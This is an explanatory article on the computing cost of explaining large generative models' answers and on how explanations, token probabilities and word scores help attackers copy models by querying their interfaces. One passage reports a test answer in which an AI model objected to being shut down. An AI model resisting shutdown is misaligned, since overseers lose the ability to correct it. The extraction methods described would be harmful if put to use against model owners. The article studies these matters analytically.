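# The Costs and Security Risks of Explaining Large Generative Models

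## How a model's answer is explained, and what it means to copy a model

A large generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and reading them does not show why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers and companies have therefore developed ways of explaining answers, partly for medicine and finance, where a bad answer can do harm. An explanation is any output, beyond the answer itself, intended to show why a model gave that answer, even if the output is incomplete or wrong.

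Explaining a model's answer takes extra computation, sometimes far more than generating the answer. The explanation also contains information about the model that someone can use to copy it or to learn whose data it was trained on.

### What can come back besides the answer

*Explainability*, a documentation page from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a prompt that contains the word "French" and that a language model completes with "cheese". Along with the completion, a provider could return word scores, which measure how much each word of the prompt raised or lowered the completion's probability. An explanation that scores each part of the input for its effect on the output is called an attribution. Some attribution methods compute Shapley values, in which a part's score is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the parts.

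In the company's example, "French" contributes most to "cheese". After a slight edit to the prompt, the model answers "pizza", and "French" again has the greatest influence, but its score is negative because it made "pizza" less likely. Aleph Alpha's *Explanation* documents a request that developers can use to find how much each section of a prompt affects each token of the completion. These scores are easy to misinterpret. Aleph Alpha treats an answer as a hallucination when the supplied context contributed nothing to it, but a correct answer that the model had learned in training would produce the same pattern.

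A provider could also return a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar input that would have led the model to a different decision. The edit that turned "cheese" into "pizza" comes close, but a person chose that edit, whereas a counterfactual method would search for one. Counterfactuals fit most naturally with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, if a bank's model turned down an applicant, the applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have changed the result.

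Token probabilities are a third possibility. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities measure how sure the model was and don't explain why, but callers receive them through the same interface as explanations, and an attacker can learn more from them than from the answer alone. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, lists the logarithms of token probabilities among the data that a caller can request.

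Training sources would be the documents in the training data that contributed most to the answer. They differ from the citations that chatbots now commonly attach. The web and file citations in OpenAI's interface, for example, identify material the model used while answering, which is much easier to record than the documents it learned from months earlier.

Lastly, a reasoning model writes intermediate text before its final answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI lets developers request these reasoning tokens in encrypted form. Developers can't read the encrypted tokens, but they can pass them back in the next turn of a conversation so that the model can continue from them.

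### The computation behind an answer

The learned numbers in a network are its weights, and N stands for how many there are. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, which mostly multiply it by matrices of weights. At the end stands a logit for each possible next token, the raw score before scores become probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

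$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so probabilities reveal the differences between logits but not their overall level. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

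The usual estimate is that a model with N weights performs about 2N operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this figure for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In that paper, N excludes the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

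A backward pass follows a forward pass and computes how the output would change with the inputs or the weights. Suppose a layer took the list x and produced y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. The backward pass starts at the output, so by the time it reaches this layer, it has already computed the rate at which the output changes with each number in y. Multiplying those rates by W with its rows and columns swapped gives the rates for x, and multiplying them by x gives the rates for the weights in W. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations and finds that each of these two products takes as many as the forward step. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) relies on the same equality to schedule the two halves of the backward pass separately.

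Somebody who wants to explain an answer often needs only the half that leads back to the input. Its end product is the input gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. (In a language model these are the numbers that stand for the tokens, since a word cannot change by a small amount.) Training needs the gradients of the weights as well. The estimates then follow by addition, shown here with a model of 70 billion weights reading 1,000 tokens:

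| What the computer works out | Operations per token | 70 billion weights, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | about 2N | 140 trillion |
| Forward pass and input gradients | about 4N | 280 trillion |
| Forward pass, input gradients and weight gradients | about 6N | 420 trillion |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular training shortcut, supports the middle row. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added beside them, so it doesn't compute gradients for the original weights. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the operations of full training, close to the ratio of 4N to 6N.

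These are rules of thumb, and N in them counts only the weights that are active for a given token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, made that adjustment for T5, a model that uses only half of its weights for any one token. Many current models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token.

The estimates are less accurate for long prompts. A transformer also compares each token with the tokens before it, an operation called attention, and that work grows with the length of the text. In the standard shape that Kaplan and colleagues assume, attention increases the 2N by a fraction equal to the prompt's length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list that stands for each token. With a width of 8,192, attention adds about 1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and doubles the 2N at about 98,000 tokens. *CWM* (2025),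 a paper on an openly released model for writing code, estimates that attention takes twice as much computation in the backward pass as in the forward pass. None of this can be skipped, because attention multiplies lists that both depend on the input, so there are no weight gradients to leave out. For the 98,000-token prompt, the forward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and input gradients bring the total to about 10N, which is two and a half times the forward pass instead of twice.

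### Access without the weights

Most users of a commercial model never have its weights. They send inputs to a programming interface over the internet and get outputs back. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these interfaces as typically revealing neither the architecture nor the parameters. Security researchers call this black-box access and contrast it with white-box access, where the user has the model itself. Black-box services differ in how much they return. One might return a single word, while another returns the word with its probability, a score for every word of the prompt and an input gradient. Both keep their weights secret, but the second gives an attacker much more information about the model.

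Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering some of its weights, by querying it. The query budget is the number of requests an attacker may send, and much of the research is on reducing it.

An early demonstration against commercial prediction services came from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their targets were small classifiers, nothing like a language model. The simplest was logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input features by a weight w, adds a constant β and squeezes the sum into a probability:

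$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The services returned this probability, to high precision, alongside the predicted class. An attacker can undo the squeezing by computing log(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the model's d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 random queries are, with high probability, enough to solve for all of them.

On Amazon's service, the attack copied a model that recognised handwritten digits in 650 queries and 70 seconds, and a model trained on a dataset called Adult in 1,485 queries. Copying two decision trees on a service called BigML required a different method, which used the confidence values to distinguish paths through a tree, and took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. In all four cases, the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts,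 but they attacked them through the services' real interfaces. Google at the time set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged for access. At that rate, the larger Amazon attack would have cost about 74 cents.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the obvious remedy, which is to return the class and withhold the probability. They still built copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as when they had the probabilities.

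### Three meanings of copying

An attacker who solves for the weights of a logistic regression gets a copy that gives the same outputs and performs equally well at the task. A copy of a neural network can perform as well as the original without giving the same outputs, and can give the same outputs without having the same weights, so it matters which of these a study measured.

For many networks, an attacker cannot recover the exact weights from outputs alone. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, explain why using a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, changing them to 4 and 1.5 leaves the network's behavior the same, so no query can distinguish the two versions. At best, an attacker can recover a functionally equivalent network,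 which gives the same output for every possible input. Even that can be infeasible. The same paper constructs small two-layer networks whose output is zero on all but a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, which an attacker has to find. With 256 possible values per input number, such a network only nine units wide already takes on the order of 17 million queries. Practical attacks on weights succeed because they assume that the target is not such a hard case.

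Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same output as the original. It depends on the test inputs. A copy can match the original on ordinary photographs but differ on doctored ones. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer. The two conflict when the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy repeats them. If a two-class model is right on 90 of 100 test cases, a perfect copy is also right on 90. Another model that is right on 95 is more accurate, but its fidelity could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of its errors the original also makes.

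A thief who wants the product without paying to develop it aims for accuracy, while an attacker who plans to use the copy for reconnaissance aims for fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. An attacker can work these out at leisure on the copy, and the closer the copy is to the original, the more of them will fool the original too.

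High fidelity is hard to reach by training alone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had the original's complete training data and training settings, and the copy still peaked at 93.4% fidelity. Fidelity is harder to measure for language models, because two models can give the same answer in different words. Copying a language model often means distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, and the natural measure of success is how well the student does on the task. A student that matches its teacher's score on a mathematics test has acquired a valuable ability, even if it shares no weights with the teacher and fails on different problems.

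### How much of the leak belongs to the explanation

An attacker who receives explanations usually receives answers too, and answers alone already leak. The quantity of interest is therefore marginal leakage: how much better an attack does with the explanation than without it, all else equal. In the notation of Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of 25 attack studies, it is

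$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

Here M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, A is the attacker, o is the ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker knows beforehand, and Q is the query budget. Only e differs between the two terms.

Suppose a new attack uses word scores and reaches 90% fidelity in 1,000 queries, where the best published attack without them reached 60%. Some of the 30-point gap may come from other improvements, such as better-chosen queries or a larger copy. If the same attack reaches 84% without the scores, the scores account for six points and the other improvements for 24, so a provider that withdrew the scores would gain very little protection.

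Oksuz and colleagues discuss an attack by Liu and colleagues on image classifiers, which used explanations to work out whether a given picture had been in the training data. It did much better than older attacks. When Liu and colleagues removed the explanations but kept the rest of the procedure, which alters parts of a picture and queries the model repeatedly, the attack still did substantially better than the older ones.

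Holding all else equal is not always possible, however. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression needs probabilities, so Tramèr and colleagues had to use other algorithms when the model returned only labels. Their factor of up to 100 therefore compares different attacks, and a better label-only attack would shrink it. The choice of M also matters. An attacker who has the probabilities and can make d + 1 queries already achieves perfect fidelity, so an explanation's marginal leakage, measured by fidelity at that number of queries, is zero. The explanation could still reduce the number of queries needed, but this would not show up in a study that reported only final fidelity.

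## The cost of scoring the words of a prompt

Scoring the words of a prompt for their effect on an answer can take about as much extra computation as reading the prompt once more, or a million times as much, depending on the method. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier estimates reads a 1,000-token prompt, and someone wants to explain the logit of the next token. A forward pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about a third of a second on hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

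### Removing words and running the model again

The simplest method removes one token, runs the model again and records how far the logit falls. Doing this for every token takes 1,000 passes, or about six minutes on the same hardware. Reusing intermediate results can halve the work. In most of today's language models, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing the 800th token leaves the results for the first 799 unchanged.

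These scores can mislead when one word's effect depends on another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier's result changes from positive to negative when "never" is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier outputs 4 for the full sentence, −4 without "never", −2 without "fails" and 2 without either. Removing one word at a time gives "never" a score of 8 and "fails" a score of 6, a total of 14, but removing both words lowers the output by only 2.

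LIME, a widely used method from 2016, removes many words at once. It makes random variants of the prompt, runs the model on each and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The weights of the linear model become the word scores. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University, used 1,000 variants per explanation, which again means 1,000 passes. For a 1,000-token prompt, the linear model has 1,001 unknowns, one per token plus a constant, so 1,000 runs are one too few to determine them all. LIME then has to add an assumption, for instance that most scores are close to zero, or score parts larger than tokens.

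### Shapley values, exact and sampled

Shapley values share the credit between words that work together. For a prompt with n parts, averaging over all orders gives part i the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over all sets of parts that leave out i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when only those parts remain. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

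The words "never" and "fails" can be added to the review sentence in two orders. Adding "never" first lowers the score from 2 to −2, and adding it after "fails" raises the score from −4 to 4. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −4 and +8, which is 2. For "fails", the changes are −6 and +6, so its Shapley value is 0. The two values sum to 2, which is the change in score from adding both words.

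The formula needs the model's score for every possible set of parts, and each added part doubles the number of sets. If the 1,000-token prompt has 20 sentences, computing their exact Shapley values takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs, or about four days on the hardware above. Computing exact values for its 1,000 tokens would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, a number with 302 digits.

Practical tools therefore estimate the scores by sampling. One approach draws random orders, adds the parts one at a time and averages the resulting changes. A hundred orders take about 1,900 runs for 20 sentences and about 100,000 runs for 1,000 tokens, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Another approach, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to results from random subsets of the parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that with the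 right weights this regression computes the same quantity as the exact formula. Liu and colleagues also used 1,000 runs per explanation for Kernel SHAP.

### Working back from the output

Someone who has the weights can use the backward pass, which covers all 1,000 tokens at once. The input gradient alone is a poor guide, because it describes only tiny changes around the actual prompt. A word may have mattered a great deal even though a slightly stronger version of it would change nothing more. Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline x′, such as an input of all zeros, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and adding up the gradients along the way:

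$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here f is the logit, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In a language model, x contains the numbers that represent the tokens, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. A sum over, say, 50 points approximates the integral. Each point needs a forward pass and an input gradient, which together take about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole explanation takes about as much as 100. The scores should add up to the difference between the logit at the prompt and at the baseline. If they are far off, 50 points were too few. The scores also depend on the baseline, and trying a second one takes the compute of about another 100 forward passes.

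Relevance propagation takes even less computation. It divides the logit among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 6 and 2. The total stays at least approximately the same, which Sarpong and Commey call a conservation rule. The original rules suited simpler networks and handled attention badly. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for attention and softmax. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes, however many tokens the prompt has.

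The table compares the methods on the same model and prompt, counting every altered prompt as full length, as if a placeholder replaced each removed word. Runs require less computation if the words are deleted instead, about half as much when a method removes half the text at random.

| Method | Cost in forward passes | Operations | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the next token, no explanation | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | no |
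| AttnLRP | about 2 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | yes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | about 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | yes |
| Removing each token in turn | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | no |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP, 1,000 variants | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | no |
| Sampled Shapley values, 1,000 tokens, 100 orders | about 100,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | no |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 sentences | 1,048,576 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | no |

A provider that moves up the table to save money gets a different explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods define importance differently, so their explanations can differ even when each method has enough computation.

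### Long answers, memory and closed weights

These counts are for a single next-token score, but most answers are longer. A method that removes words can keep the original answer fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it after each removal. This takes one pass over the altered prompt and the answer together, so a 500-token answer makes each run use about one and a half times as much compute. The same runs also give a separate score for each token of the answer.

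Alternatively, the model writes a new answer after each removal, and the method compares the texts. This takes about the same number of operations, but generating the 500 tokens one after another uses the hardware much less efficiently. Prices reflect the difference. Liu and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a thousand runs on a 1,000-token prompt cost about $2.50 if each returns one token, and $7.50 if each returns 500.

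Gradient methods lose their advantage on long answers if the user wants a separate explanation for each token, because each answer token then needs its own backward pass. For 500 answer tokens and 50 steps, integrated gradients needs 50 forward and 25,000 backward passes, far more than the 1,000 passes that removing each prompt token takes. Explaining the probability of the whole answer avoids the extra passes, but it combines the reasons for 500 token choices into one set of scores.

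Reasoning traces also make the words of a prompt harder to score. If the method keeps the trace fixed, the trace may repeat a fact that the method has removed from the prompt, making the removal seem unimportant. If the model writes a new trace for each run, a thousand runs require generating a thousand traces, each often thousands of tokens long.

Backward passes also need more memory. In a plain forward pass, the system can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. A model with 70 billion weights commonly has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, these outputs fill 1.3 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 131 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, almost as much as the 140 gigabytes of the weights. Each layer also has other results to store. To save memory, the system can store only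 some of the results and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass for each backward pass, which raises the total for integrated gradients from 100 passes to 150.

None of this helps a customer who lacks the weights and can only send altered prompts. The provider could score all 1,000 tokens in two passes, while the customer has to pay for 1,000 requests. Some interfaces return no probabilities, or return them only for text the model has just written, so the customer has to compare whole answers. Liu and colleagues describe a user who wants to save money by cutting unneeded examples from a long prompt. Using LIME to check which examples matter on 50 test cases takes 50,000 requests to GPT-4o and costs more than $100, which can exceed the savings from the shorter prompt. For their own study, they spent about $20,000 on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.

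### Fewer parts and fewer runs

The most direct way to reduce the computation is to score larger parts of the prompt. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for meaningful sections of a programming request. The tool splits English text with a small language model and code with a parser. It then removes sections in different combinations, runs the model on what remains and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. In the paper's example, grouping 200 tokens into 8 sections reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

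Even with this saving, Vitale and colleagues dropped inputs with more than 12 sections from their exact calculations, because each would have needed more than 4,096 combinations. Comparing the answers also takes computation, since the similarity measures analyse the structure of code or run another neural network. In a basic test on models of up to 32 billion weights, FeatureSHAP consistently gave almost no credit to an inserted irrelevant sentence that left the model's output unchanged. It is harder to check whether the sections that do matter get the right share of credit. The 37 people who judged the explanations found them meaningful, but these judges came from the researchers' own academic network.

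A second saving is possible because most parts of a long prompt barely affect a given statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains an answer about Antarctic weather that an 8-billion-weight Llama model generated from a 98-sentence context. Removing the sentences one at a time would take 98 runs, but ContextCite takes 32. Each run leaves out a random set of sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability p of the original answer, converted to log(p/(1 − p)) so that it has no upper or lower limit. The method then fits a linear model to these values, with a penalty on nonzero sentence scores. Ordinarily, 32 equations can't determine 98 scores, but here only two sentences mattered much, and the penalty favours solutions with few nonzero scores.

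Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on two small language models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat attention weights, a simple gradient score and removing one sentence at a time. It compares less favorably on short prompts, since removing each of 20 sentences in turn takes only 20 runs, fewer than the 32 ContextCite used.

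A linear model can't represent "never fails", where the effect belongs to the pair. SPEX looks for such interactions. It writes the model's output as a sum of patterns, one for each possible group of words:

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

Here m records which words remain, k is a group of words, ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of words in the group that remain, and F(k) is the strength of the group's pattern. For the invented scores above, the pair "never fails" has a strength of 3, "never" alone has −1 and "fails" alone has 0. The sum has 2ⁿ terms for n words, but nearly all of them are close to zero. Kang and colleagues use an error-correcting code, a scheme for repairing garbled messages, to choose which words to mask, so that they can identify the group responsible from how the output changes.

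The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, n, so SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts, while earlier interaction methods could handle only around 20. For 100 parts, an exhaustive method would have to consider 79 million groups of up to five parts. SPEX needs far fewer runs, about 20,000, but that is still a lot for one explanation of a large model. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of masking up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. However, the models were small, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the tests covered only a handful of datasets.

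*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets similar explanations with about a tenth of the runs, which would be around 2,000 for 100 parts. It uses the fact that important groups of words usually contain smaller important groups, a structure that decision trees learn well. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random maskings, trains a set of trees to predict the results and extracts the interactions from the trees. Fitting the trees takes time, so the measured speedup over SPEX was only about threefold on a small text model and fivefold on an image-and-text model. The trees did poorly on simulated interactions without the nested structure, so ProxySPEX could easily miss a three-word effect that doesn't show up in any pair or single word.

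A provider that expects many requests could also train a separate network to predict the scores directly. Each explanation then takes a single run of that network, but training it also takes computation. If the training data consisted of 10,000 explanations that each took 1,000 runs of the model, the network would have to replace about 10,000 later explanations before it saved any computation, and a new version of the model might require retraining it.

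### Explaining one model with another

Liu and colleagues propose running LIME or Kernel SHAP on a cheap model and using the result to explain an expensive one. The method relies on evidence that language models often behave alike on similar inputs. It includes two checks because they sometimes behave differently.

The first takes place once per task. It samples inputs on which both models give the same answer and explains each input twice, once with each model. Then it compares how well the two explanations predict the expensive model:

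$$d = q_{\text{proxy}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{own}}$$

Here q is the fidelity of an explanation. The test keeps sampling until a 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or below zero, and it accepts the cheap model only if the interval is above zero. If the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs, the test rejects the cheap model. The second check compares the two models' answers on each new input. If they differ, the system uses the expensive model for the explanation.

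Fidelity has a narrower meaning here than in model extraction. LIME's linear model copies the language model's behavior only around one prompt, and its fidelity is how often it predicts the language model's output on altered versions of that prompt. Liu and colleagues report over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost for GPT-4o, but the 90% is relative to the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations. On short film-review sentences, GPT-4o's own LIME explanations predicted its output 91.7% of the time, and explanations from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B predicted it 89.6% of the time. On full-length film reviews, the figures were 78.4% and 70.9%, so Qwen's explanations had about 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's but were wrong on more than a quarter of the altered reviews.

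The 9.5% also assumes that the cheap model is free, since it matches the average of the paper's figures for cheap models that run on the user's own machines at no charge. If the user pays the listed prices for the cheap model, the same average is 12.6% with the best choice for each task. For multiple-choice questions, the cost stays near 18% even when the cheap model is free, because the models disagree more often and the expensive one has to be used. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported an overall figure of 11%.

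Screening can be a large part of the cost of a small job. Screening 50 inputs at 1,000 runs each takes the same 50,000 requests that the method was meant to avoid, so someone with only 50 cases to explain may save nothing. For the 2,210 sentences of the film-review test set, the same check adds at most about 2%.

The small model is least reliable on tasks that require reasoning. On high-school chemistry questions, explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's output only 58.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations. The figure rose to 73.4% when only questions that both models answered alike were counted, so much of the method's reliability here depends on the second check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small and large models may diverge on complex logic. All the models they tested date from 2024 and none produces a long reasoning trace, so the saving on today's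 reasoning models could be smaller.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. If the expensive model had learned a bias in training that the cheap model lacks, both could still approve the same loan application, and the cheap model's explanation would not show the bias. Proxy explanations are therefore better suited to shortening prompts than to auditing a model. This weakness is an advantage for security, because word scores computed from an openly available model give an attacker almost no information about the secret one.

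### Who pays for the extra runs

Customers who compute an explanation by querying the model themselves pay for every run, because each run is a separate request. When the provider offers explanations as a service, the customer sends one request and the provider does all the runs. If the provider charged only for the tokens in that request, it would earn a quarter of a cent for the 1,000-token prompt at GPT-4o's listed price. The 1,000 runs used for a LIME explanation would otherwise sell for $2.50.

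Charging for every internal run solves that problem but makes the price hard to predict, because it depends on how many parts the prompt has and how finely the customer wants them scored. The provider could instead fix the number of runs, as ContextCite does with 32, and accept less accurate scores when many parts matter. If its serving software can run backward passes, the provider could also use AttnLRP, which about doubles the computation needed to process the prompt.

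Flat pricing also makes abuse easier. If each request triggered 1,000 runs, a client allowed 60 requests a minute could make the provider carry out 60,000 runs a minute. Someone who wanted only to run up the provider's costs would send the longest prompt the service accepts and ask for scores on every token. Limiting the computation each client can use, rather than the number of requests, would stop this.

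The number of requests also understates what an attacker can learn. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries to an ordinary interface gets the results of 1,000 runs. If the interface also returns word scores, each response can summarise hundreds of further runs that the attacker did not request or pay for. Researchers have used such scores to copy classifiers.

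## The cost of tracing answers to training data and internal features

Tracing an answer to the training documents behind it, or to the concepts active inside the model, usually requires a large computation beforehand, whereas a provider can start scoring the words of a prompt as soon as the prompt arrives. This work can take more computing power than training the model, but the provider does it once and can reuse the result to explain many answers.

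### What an influence function measures

The most direct way to find out how much a training document contributed to an answer is to train the model again without it and compare the answers. With millions of documents, this would take millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model instead. It calculates how the weights would shift if a document z counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the answer:

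$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the answer. L is the loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Each ∇ is a list with one rate of change per weight. The Hessian, H, has one row and one column per weight, and it describes how the slope of the average training loss in each direction changes as each weight changes. Dividing I(z) by the number of training documents estimates the effect on f of adding one more copy of z.

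A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to check the formula. Suppose the model always predicts θ, its loss is half the squared error, and its 100 training numbers average 5. Training then sets θ to 5. For a new number, 25, the slope of the loss is 5 − 25 = −20, and H is 1. The influence on θ is therefore 20, so adding one copy of the new number should raise θ by 20/100, to 5.2. Retraining on all 101 numbers gives 5.198.

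For a model with 70 billion weights, H has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries. Standard methods for inverting a matrix take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of rows, here about 3.4 × 10³². At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier, inverting H would take 27 billion years.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the inverse may not exist, because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum and many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. They substitute a better-behaved matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. The formula then estimates something narrower than the effect of retraining, which is how the weights would move to fit the document better while staying close to their present values and outputs. Earlier studies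 had found that influence functions poorly predict what happens when a neural network is retrained, and Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates only against the narrower quantity.

### Replacing one huge matrix with many small ones

EK-FAC makes the matrix manageable by treating each layer separately. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block of the matrix still has 67 million rows. EK-FAC approximates that block with two matrices of 8,192 rows each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting both takes about 10¹² operations, compared with 3 × 10²³ for the full block. EK-FAC then corrects the scale with one more number per weight, so it stores three numbers for every weight in a square layer.

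Older methods needed up to thousands of steps for each answer, and each step took at least as much computation as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate and, over several answers, orders of magnitude faster, because it is fitted only once per model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million analysed weights, fitting took 1.17 hours and the comparisons between documents took 3.6 seconds.

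Searching the documents still takes a lot of computation because the formula needs the gradient ∇L for every candidate document. Computing each gradient takes about as much work as training on that document, or 6N operations per token. Grosse and colleagues point out that searching a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they put in the millions of dollars, and that a simple implementation would repeat the search for every answer.

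The researchers reduced the computation per answer by sharing one search among many answers. The gradient of a training document doesn't depend on which answer is being explained, so the system can compute it once and compare it with hundreds of answers held in memory in compressed form. Most of their experiments scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, on models of up to 52 billion weights. By the 6N estimate, such a scan with the largest model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, as many as reading 15 million prompts of 1,000 tokens. Sharing the scan among 100 answers reduces this to the equivalent of 150,000 prompts per answer, which is still more than sampled Shapley values took in the earlier comparison.

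### Matching text and measuring influence

Grosse and colleagues also tried filtering the corpus first. They used TF-IDF, a standard search technique, to score documents by how many words they shared with the prompt and answer, with rarer words counting for more. They then calculated influence only for the 10,000 best matches. Text matching takes far less computation because it doesn't need gradients or the model's weights, but it can miss documents that shaped the answer.

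In one of their test answers, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential documents mostly shared short phrases with the answer. One was a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the model with 52 billion weights, the top document was a scene from a novel in which a ship's crew talks with its computer, Hal, before leaving it behind. The scene shares few words with the answer, so a word search could easily rank it too low.

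Matching can also find documents that had almost no effect. Grosse and colleagues found that a training document's influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases of the answer came before those of the prompt. A word count is the same for either order. A match therefore shows that the words were in the training data, but it is weak evidence that the document changed the model's behavior.

Even an accurate list of influential documents may explain only part of an answer. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. The rest came from a great many documents with small effects. These results also concern pretrained models, so they show how a response became available to the assistant but not why later training favored it.

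### Storing compressed gradients

A provider could avoid repeated scans by saving each document's gradient, but a full gradient has one number for every weight in the model. At two bytes per number, a 70-billion-weight model would need 140 gigabytes per document. Grosse and colleagues rejected the idea because reading gradients from disk would take longer than computing them again.

Random projection makes storage practical. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list of k numbers, chosen so that two gradients which pointed in similar directions still do so approximately. The matrix to invert then has k rows instead of billions. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, estimate the operations this takes with a method called TRAK. With N for the number of weights, their formula is

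$$C \approx 6NT\,n_{\text{train}} + (6NT + 2kN + 4k^2)\,n + 2N(3T + k)\,n_{\text{test}} + k^3$$

where T is the number of tokens per document, n_train the number of documents used to train the model, n the number in the corpus to search, and n_test the number of answers to explain. The table applies it to their largest example, a language model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 80 million documents of 2,048 tokens, with k = 15,360.

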